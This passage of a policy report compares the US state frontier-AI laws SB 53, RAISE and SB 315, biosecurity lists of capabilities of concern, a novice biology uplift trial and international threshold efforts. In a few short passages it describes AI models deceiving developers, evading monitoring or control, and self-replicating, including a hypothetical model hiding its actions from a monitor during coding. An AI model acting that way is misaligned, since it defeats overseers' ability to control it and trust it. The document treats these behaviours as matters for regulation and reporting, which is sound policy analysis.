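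The report has no legal effect and takes no position on any bill. It relies on an international scientific review led by Bengio for its account of the risks and adds no list of dangerous capabilities of its own. The review found clear evidence of harms such as scams and biased outputs, but only growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The legislature later named the last three risks in the opening findings of its law.

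Much of the advice was about thresholds for deciding which developers a law should cover. Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold, based on the size of the company, the cost of training, the model's test results, and the model's effect on the public.

They advised against general measures of company size, because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models. They would use training compute only as a first filter. Test results and real-world impact fit the purpose of a safety law better, but it was unclear which tests officials could trust. They wanted officials to be able to change both the measure the legislature chose and its threshold.

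The group also wanted developers to disclose more. It cited an index that scored 14 major developers on how open they are about their models. The average scores were 47% for risks, 31% for how developers reduce those risks, and 15% for the models' effects after release. The group recommended legal protection for outside researchers because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety testing.

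The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It said the state should start with a narrow set of harms, so that serious reports don't get lost among minor ones, and widen the set later if necessary.

### The definition in SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, also wrote the new bill, SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. After amendments on 5 September, the Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

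AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
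- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't explain the two figures, and they don't come from the working group's advice on thresholds. They are far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so a plot that could kill 200 people would count as a catastrophic risk under California's law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. A developer that looks only for risks that meet its own threshold could miss some that the law covers.

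California's wording also leaves gaps. The cyberattack entry doesn't apply when a human is in charge, so it wouldn't cover a criminal directing a model step by step to shut down a hospital network, however many patients died. The EU's entry on cyber offence, by contrast, includes help for human attackers. California also leaves out manipulation. If a model helped 20 people carry out separate chemical attacks that killed five people each, the 100 deaths wouldn't meet the definition, because no single incident killed more than 50.

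The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This resembles the marginal-risk test in company frameworks, except that a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers. This should limit the "risk creep" the Frontier Model Forum warned about.

### Who must do what

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

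Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe, among other things, how the developer:

- sets and tests thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards and reviews them before a release or extensive internal use
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- secures unreleased model weights
- manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight.

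The legislature defined the harm and left each company to set its own capability thresholds. A company can change its thresholds if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

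All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
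- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only entry on SB 53's list of reportable incidents that doesn't require harm, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. If a hostile state stole a frontier model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until someone was hurt. The EU code requires developers to report such a theft within five days.

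The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under that clause for failing to.

### Which advice became law

The legislature praised the working group's principles in the opening findings, but it adopted only some of them.

| What the group recommended | What SB 53 does |
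|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Requires both from large developers, partly as summaries |
| Combine mandatory and voluntary incident reports | Developers must report, and the public may |
| Begin with a narrow set of incidents | Lists four |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adds protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| Don't rely on compute alone | Uses compute for all duties, and revenue as well for the heavier ones |
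| Protect outside researchers who test models | Offers no such protection |
| Disclose data sources and effects after release | Requires neither |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Requires yearly recommendations, but only the legislature can change the law |

The revenue test is hard to reconcile with the group's warning about company size. The law doesn't require a safety framework from a start-up with $100 million in revenue, even if its model is very dangerous, and a developer that reaches the same capability with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under the law. The benefit of using revenue and compute is certainty, because a company can check both before it starts training, which it can't do with test results.

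California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider how early and how easily a company can tell that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria closely match three that Bommasani and colleagues proposed for choosing thresholds.

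The yearly review doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so no official is required to report a problem if the three kinds of conduct in that definition turn out to be the wrong ones.

### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act used a different definition, "critical harm", with a minimum of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repeats California's definition almost word for word.

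Illinois then passed SB 315, by 110 to 0 in the state's House and 52 to 5 in its Senate (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
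| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through listed conduct | Same as California | Closely follows California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |

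New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and is funded by the large developers it oversees. From 2028, the office will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the definition of catastrophic risk, which California leaves out of its review. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

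Illinois' main addition is the audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give the state the full report on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

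This kind of audit should reveal whether a company is ignoring its own framework, but it may miss problems with a lax framework that the company does follow, since the company still writes the thresholds.

California has considered two other measures on who may audit or certify AI. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models.

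### A dangerous finding without any harm

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and nobody has been hurt.

Under California law, the finding isn't a critical safety incident, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. The developer might report it to the state in the next quarterly summary, but that summary covers only risks from internal use. If the developer thinks the danger would arise only after release, it can probably leave the finding out.

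If the company releases the model on 1 June, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment by that day, though it may redact details that would endanger the public. If it shelves the model, it doesn't have to publish anything about it. A safety employee who thinks the company is creating a specific and substantial danger could still warn the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate.

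The result is the same in New York, which defines an incident the same way, and probably in Illinois. Illinois requires developers to send regular summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency agency (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)). From 2028 an auditor might come across such a finding, but the public would see only the high-level summary.

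By contrast, President Biden's revoked order would have required the company to share the test results with the federal government, and the EU code requires the company to include them in the model report at launch.

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that its model, during ordinary coding work, hid its actions from the monitoring system to finish a task. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company has to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March, even if nobody was hurt. Neither state would require an incident report if the model had done the same thing in an exercise designed to provoke deception.

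### What has come of the reports

Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly anonymized summaries starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. The public can so far see mainly the companies' own documents, such as the compliance frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

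Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to enforce the law through media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems largely right. The office must review the incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't authorize it to test models. If a developer decides that an incident doesn't meet the definition, the office may never hear of it.

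Federal law could still displace the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The debate over preemption had already begun when New York passed the first version of its act. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine still described the three laws as an emerging common model, which suggests that neither Congress nor the courts had displaced them by then.

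California and New York can also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. The standard can be a non-binding guidance document, but a developer that chooses this route and then fails to follow the guidance violates state law. In principle, a state could use this clause to give legal force to voluntary federal practices, such as those that NIST, NSA and CISA wrote for incidents during training. Illinois has a similar clause that also covers risk mitigation and audits (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

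### Defining harm or defining capabilities

The main objection to a harm-based definition is that officials learn of a danger too late. The beginner in the example needs to succeed only once, and the pathogen may have spread by the time the incident report is due. A capability-based definition would let the state act when the test result comes in.

This objection is strongest against the incident reports. The rest of the law applies before anyone is hurt, since a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and developers must already have thresholds and safeguards. But developers mostly meet those duties by writing documents on their own schedule. Except for the deception entry, the 15-day and 72-hour reporting deadlines depend on harm or an imminent threat of it.

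Defenders of the harm-based approach can reply that lists of capabilities in a statute become outdated. OpenAI and the chairs of the EU code both cut entries from their main lists in the first half of 2025. A legislature can't easily keep up with such changes, but a threshold of 50 deaths won't need the same updating. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that if the state defines reportable incidents by their outcomes, it can learn of dangers that nobody thought to list.

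SB 53 gets only part of that benefit, because it counts only harm from three kinds of conduct. If faulty AI-written code shut down a power grid and 60 people died, the incident might not count, since the model didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control. The three entries are in effect a short list of capabilities, and can become outdated like any other such list.

A state could avoid both problems by requiring developers to report promptly when a model reaches a threshold in their own published framework. The legislature wouldn't have to list any capabilities, because SB 53 already requires companies to set the thresholds, and officials would hear about the pathogen result within days. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such reports. This requirement would give companies a reason to set their thresholds higher, so it would work best if an auditor or a state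 agency could also challenge the thresholds.

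## Biologists' lists of capabilities of concern

Since 2004, biologists have kept lists of the kinds of experiment that could make a microbe more dangerous. These lists start from work that could lead to harm, while the state laws start from the harm itself. AI researchers have recently borrowed the biologists' categories.

### The Fink committee's seven experiments

In the early 2000s, journals published several controversial experiments on viruses, and Congress added billions of dollars for research on defence against biological attacks. Some of that research would produce knowledge that an attacker could use. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, convened a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its task was to review the rules on research with dangerous microbes, judge whether those rules could prevent misuse, and recommend changes that would still allow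 legitimate work.

The committee's report, National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), found that existing rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from accidents. But nobody had the authority to ask, before an experiment began, whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits. The committee wanted experts to review in advance any experiment that would:

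- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe cause more severe disease, or make a harmless one cause disease
- help a microbe spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it evade diagnosis or detection
- make a microbe or toxin easier to use as a weapon.

Each entry describes an effect rather than a particular microbe. The committee chose experiments that were already feasible or soon would be, and left out scenarios it considered improbable. It reported deliberating at length but did not mention a vote or scoring method. It limited the list to microbes and their products, but expected that later versions would have to cover more kinds of threat.

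The list had no legal force. The committee proposed reviewing projects that fell into any of the seven classes, and decided against prohibiting whole areas of research. Researchers would state on a form whether their project fell into one of the classes. A biosafety committee at their institution would weigh the benefits against the dangers and pass difficult cases to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. About 400 of these local committees already existed to oversee genetic engineering.

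The committee preferred scientists to govern themselves because so much depended on the details of each case. It also feared that vague categories would deter people from biodefence research. Scientists made a similar complaint about federal rules in 2026.

### From effects to named agents

The committee also proposed a permanent advisory board that would revisit the seven classes from time to time. The Department of Health and Human Services chartered one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in March 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. A transcript from NSABB (2005) shows that members took their oaths on 30 June 2005 and heard a presentation on the seven classes that day, in a session on criteria for identifying dual-use research.

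Federal policies on dual-use research followed in 2012 and 2014, and guidance on pathogens that could cause a pandemic followed in 2017. The dual-use policies added a list of pathogens, which the Fink committee had left out. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes federal oversight under these policies as built around that limited list. An experiment generally needed extra review only if it involved a listed agent and might also have a listed effect.

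With a list of agents, a laboratory or an inspector can tell at once whether a rule applies, because the laboratory knows which organisms it keeps. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, accept that such lists are still useful for export controls and law enforcement. But they cite many critics, one of whom called the lists "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. Modern biotechnology can move parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous trait may turn up in a microbe that isn't on any list. The lists also fall behind the science and can make people feel safer than they are. A 2006 report from the National Academies urged policymakers to look instead at the properties that make a pathogen a threat, and at how new technology could change them.

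Lists of effects are harder to apply. A scientist has to predict the result of an experiment, then judge whether the effect would be large enough to matter, and competent reviewers can disagree about both.

In a 2024 policy, the government moved partway towards defining research of concern by its effects. The higher-priority of the policy's two categories covered work that could give a pathogen pandemic potential, whichever pathogen the researchers started from. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

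### The same list with a harsher consequence

The White House missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a shift from a "list-based" approach to a "risk-based" one. The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work with any biological agent counts as such research if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and is capable of doing significant harm to society.

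The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that most of the policy's seven outcomes appeared in the Fink report. The policy combines drug resistance and evading detection in one entry, and has separate entries for making a population more susceptible to an agent and for recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

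After two decades, the government has come back to something close to the Fink committee's list, but with much harsher consequences. The committee wanted a listed effect to start a discussion among experts, whereas the 2026 policy makes research with such an effect ineligible for federal money. If a project only might have such an effect, an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it.

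Wording that is good enough to start a discussion may be too vague for a ban. Suppose a laboratory wants to study how a slow-spreading, treatable bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, to design a better one. Drug resistance is on the list, so whether the ban applies depends on whether the work could do significant harm to society. The policy's example of such harm is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the medical benefits. The lead scientist has to decide whether the ban applies before applying for funding, and confirm the decision in writing. A wrong decision could mean losing federal funding for up to five years, so the scientist might reasonably choose a different project.

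This seems to be happening with tuberculosis. In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects as possible gain-of-function research, and about half were on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a news report. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said in the same report that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports. Wain-Hobson, by contrast, welcomed the case-by-case review of doubtful projects because no list can cover everything biologists might do.

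Much of the system is not yet in place. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) published a summary on 17 November that describes the July policy but no agency guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued that guidance and set up the reviews. NIH is also rewriting the genetic-engineering guidelines on which the Fink committee based its review system. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards.

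The policy places few restrictions on AI. If a scientist proposes to make an agent that a computer model designed, the usual rules apply. Purely computational work is allowed, even when it produces designs for new agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Federal money could therefore fund a model with every ability that biologists worry about, as long as nobody makes what it designs. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

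### Applying the categories to AI

Pannu and colleagues had already translated the research categories into AI capabilities. Their paper came out on 8 May 2025, three days after President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy that the paper used as its source.

The eight authors worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Stanford, Fordham University's law school and Carnegie Mellon University, and included specialists in public health, law and chemistry. No government or company convened them. They took the 13 research outcomes in the 2024 policy, nine for dual-use research in general and four for pathogens with pandemic potential, and wrote examples of what an AI model might do to bring each one about. They didn't survey other experts or vote. The list has no legal effect, and they call it illustrative.

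Biologists' lists mainly cover biological AI models, which are trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Unlike chatbots, these models may output a design for a molecule. The risk is hard to separate from the benefit. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper on reviewing such models, notes that a model able to design a treatment for influenza could also help someone make a virus better at infecting cells.

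| Research outcome | Corresponding AI capability, in broad terms |
|---|---|
| An agent spreads more easily, causes worse disease or is more toxic | Designing or predicting changes that strengthen these traits |
| It survives longer outside the body or disperses more easily | Modelling and designing its stability |
| It infects new species or tissues | Designing changes to what it can infect |
| It evades detection, treatment or immunity | Designing agents against which existing tests, drugs or vaccines work less well |
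| It affects some populations more than others | Designing agents with such selective effects |
| Someone creates or obtains a pandemic pathogen | Helping with the laboratory work, or with getting around controls on access |

Several entries also cover methods for producing training data. Data on what biological sequences do is scarce, and Pannu and colleagues see this as a main limit on what the models can learn.

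The biologists ranked the entries only roughly, putting the four pandemic categories first because a contagious microbe can keep spreading, while a toxin or a non-contagious microbe harms a limited number of people. They knew that this departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which focuses more on smaller, more common accidents. The ranking fits the company frameworks, which concentrate on very large harms.

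The list also differs from those of most companies, which worry first about a novice who gets help with a known threat (OpenAI's High level). Only the last row of the table is close to that. The other rows mostly concern making a biological agent more dangerous, which usually takes an expert and is closer to OpenAI's Critical level. A company that tests only for help to novices could miss most of the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues list.

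They wrote in 2025 that scientists had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, in immune evasion. They also knew of no published outside assessment of a biological AI model's security risks. They therefore presented the list as a plan for tests that mostly didn't exist. The list doesn't include thresholds, though they wanted developers to set them in advance and link them to specific safeguards.

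These models are especially hard to test. Evaluators can test a chatbot with written questions, but finding out whether a newly designed biological agent works normally requires making it, and making a dangerous one could cause the kind of accident the testing is meant to prevent. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure a similar skill on a harmless subject. Someone then has to show that success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one.

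### A working group on comparing results

In August 2026 NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice. The group addresses a related problem, that published test results may not be comparable even for the same model. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gives technical advice. The participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological tests of AI systems, so the group spans a political divide that most of the other bodies do not.

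The project document, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, explains how evaluations of the same model can produce different results. A score applies to a particular system tested under a particular procedure. The system includes the model's instructions, tools, safeguards and settings, and the procedure includes the tasks, the scoring and the baseline. Evaluators who set a model's reasoning effort to "high" may get a different score from those who set it to "max", and reports don't always state which setting the evaluators used.

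Suppose one laboratory reports that a model correctly answers 60% of a set of biology questions, and another reports 75% for the same model. The second score might be higher because that laboratory allowed web searches and counted the best of three attempts. Unless both laboratories publish their settings, a reader might wrongly conclude that the developer improved the model between the tests. Even if the settings match, two tests may measure different skills, which better reporting can't fix.

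The group plans four initial products:

- a shared research agenda
- a classification of biological tests by what each one examines and what its results can establish
- a common template for reporting results
- an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards and release.

The exercise may be the most revealing. If two participants see the same result and only one would hold the model back, the group wants to know whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or applied different thresholds. The answer would help in interpreting the Frontier Model Forum's list of members' biological thresholds, because the companies use different baselines and describe different attackers.

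Participation is by invitation, and the group doesn't publish its membership. Participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The project document doesn't explain how the group will settle disagreements. Use of the group's products will be voluntary, and the group won't test or certify models, approve company frameworks or advise on particular releases. Like the chemical and biological group in NIST's consortium, it works on how to measure a capability and leaves others to decide what level is unacceptable.

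The group's strictest limit is that participants may discuss only material that is already lawfully public, and only at a general level. This is probably necessary to have Chinese and American evaluators in one group, and it keeps dangerous details from spreading. But some companies don't publish their biological tests for fear of helping attackers, so the group can't compare the tests on which those companies base their decisions. Pannu and colleagues had suggested a secure private system through which developers could show their tests to each other and to their own governments. The two arrangements could coexist, though only the private one would give access to the unpublished results.

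NTI also wants evaluators to be clear about what a finding proves. A safeguard evaluation shows whether particular protections block harmful help, but not whether the model could give that help without them. Capability evaluations and uplift studies don't measure biological risk directly, because attackers may still lack materials or a laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

The last row of the table, help with laboratory work, shows how a listed capability becomes a test. Evaluators usually begin with written questions. By 2025 leading models were beating experts on several such benchmarks, including ones about planning and troubleshooting experiments. As with DualChem, though, a good score doesn't show that a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory.

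*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study came from Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models. The Forum and another funder each had a seat on the advisory board and commented on the design, but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main question before they began, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

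The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used stand-in materials, and the models ran without the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology.

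The main outcome was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The difference is not evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks, since two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with AI access lowering the chance of success. The researchers chose this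 analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

"No significant difference" is therefore a weak finding. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had.

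In the earlier worked example, the limit on risk allowed success at the critical step to rise from 5% to 7.5%, a factor of 1.5. The trial's interval extends well above and below 1.5, so a company with that threshold couldn't have used the trial to tell whether mid-2025 models had crossed it. The trial does make very large effects unlikely for those models and users. It also adds a figure to a debate in which the Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief had left "significant" uplift undefined.

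Records of how people used the models suggest why good benchmark scores didn't carry over to lab work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and higher than every other resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and a beginner may not notice such errors. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

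Some of these obstacles may already be smaller. The participants mostly used models that were available in June 2025. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues also pointed to specialised biology tools that make fewer errors with sequences, and they expected people to get better at using AI. They warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, or of what a model could do when connected to other laboratory tools.

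The trial can't show whether later models are safe or dangerous. It also doesn't cover most of what Pannu and colleagues listed, because it tested general-purpose chatbots with beginners, not biological AI models with experts. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

The internet group's results will stay useful longer because they don't depend on any AI model. They show how rarely beginners finish this kind of work without AI, and the designers of the next trial can use them to choose easier milestones or recruit more people. The next trial will still be slow. This trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and almost another six months to publish. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, every model in the trial was more than a year old.

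## International attempts to agree on thresholds and standards

Governments have agreed on a few broad kinds of dangerous capability, but not on a threshold for any of them. They came closest to promising shared thresholds in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired.

### Two promises in Seoul

Companies made the first promise, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The 16 original signatories included the main American developers, Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Before the next summit, in France, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each company also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of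 situations that would cross them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company wouldn't develop or deploy it.

The commitments don't name any dangerous capabilities, so each of the 16 companies could keep its promise with a different list. A company may base its thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can check whether a model has crossed them. It should seek input from its home government only "as appropriate".

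The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In December 2025, SaferAI found only 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight signatories had apparently still not published one ten months after the deadline.

Governments made the second promise the next day, when 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks:

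- meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example through deception, by getting around safeguards, or by replicating without explicit human approval.

This list is shorter than the one in President Biden's 2023 order, which also covered cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. The first entry leaves out help for a government's own weapons programme. The ministers didn't explain these omissions.

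The signatory countries planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to define dangerous AI capabilities and identify the thresholds at which the risk would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. That description was generous, because the statement has no legal force and doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the results. China joined the discussions but didn't sign.

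### What became of the thresholds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, did some of the early work on thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes the public consultation and survey of 166 experts that it held between August and October 2024. On 7 February 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI institute held a two-hour session on thresholds at a side event of the French summit. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from the EU AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum, along with specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace.

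The organisers' summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, describes an "emerging consensus" among developers, who often set thresholds for CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Participants disagreed about whether numerical risk limits like those in aviation and nuclear power could be used for AI. Sceptics pointed to the lack of incident data and the many possible uses of a general-purpose model. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also young when discussion of its thresholds began. Several participants warned that experts might neglect risks outside their own fields.

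Participants in the session recognised that a threshold is partly a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, which may explain why technical experts couldn't set thresholds by themselves. They proposed no threshold and left questions open, including what should happen when a model crosses one.

The main summit had other priorities. France had rebranded it as the AI Action Summit, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised to publish frameworks by then. No later summit seems to have adopted the shared thresholds the ministers wanted.

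### Joint tests by government institutes

A smaller group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has worked on how to test models. It was founded in November 2024 by the EU and government institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their *Mission Statement*, the members said they wanted to align their research, testing and guidance.

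They have published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test covering several languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third, the largest so far. In one part, led by Singapore, participants used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. In the other, led by the UK, three institutes ran two open models through existing sets of hacking exercises and varied settings such as the number of attempts.

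According to the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants mainly wanted to understand the problems of testing agents. They weren't trying to decide whether any model was dangerous, and they didn't name the models.

Measurement errors would affect any shared threshold. Two language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and they disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. If countries agreed that an agent must behave safely in 95% of tasks, judges with those error rates couldn't reliably show whether it did. In the hacking exercises, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Two countries with the same threshold could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one had better test software.

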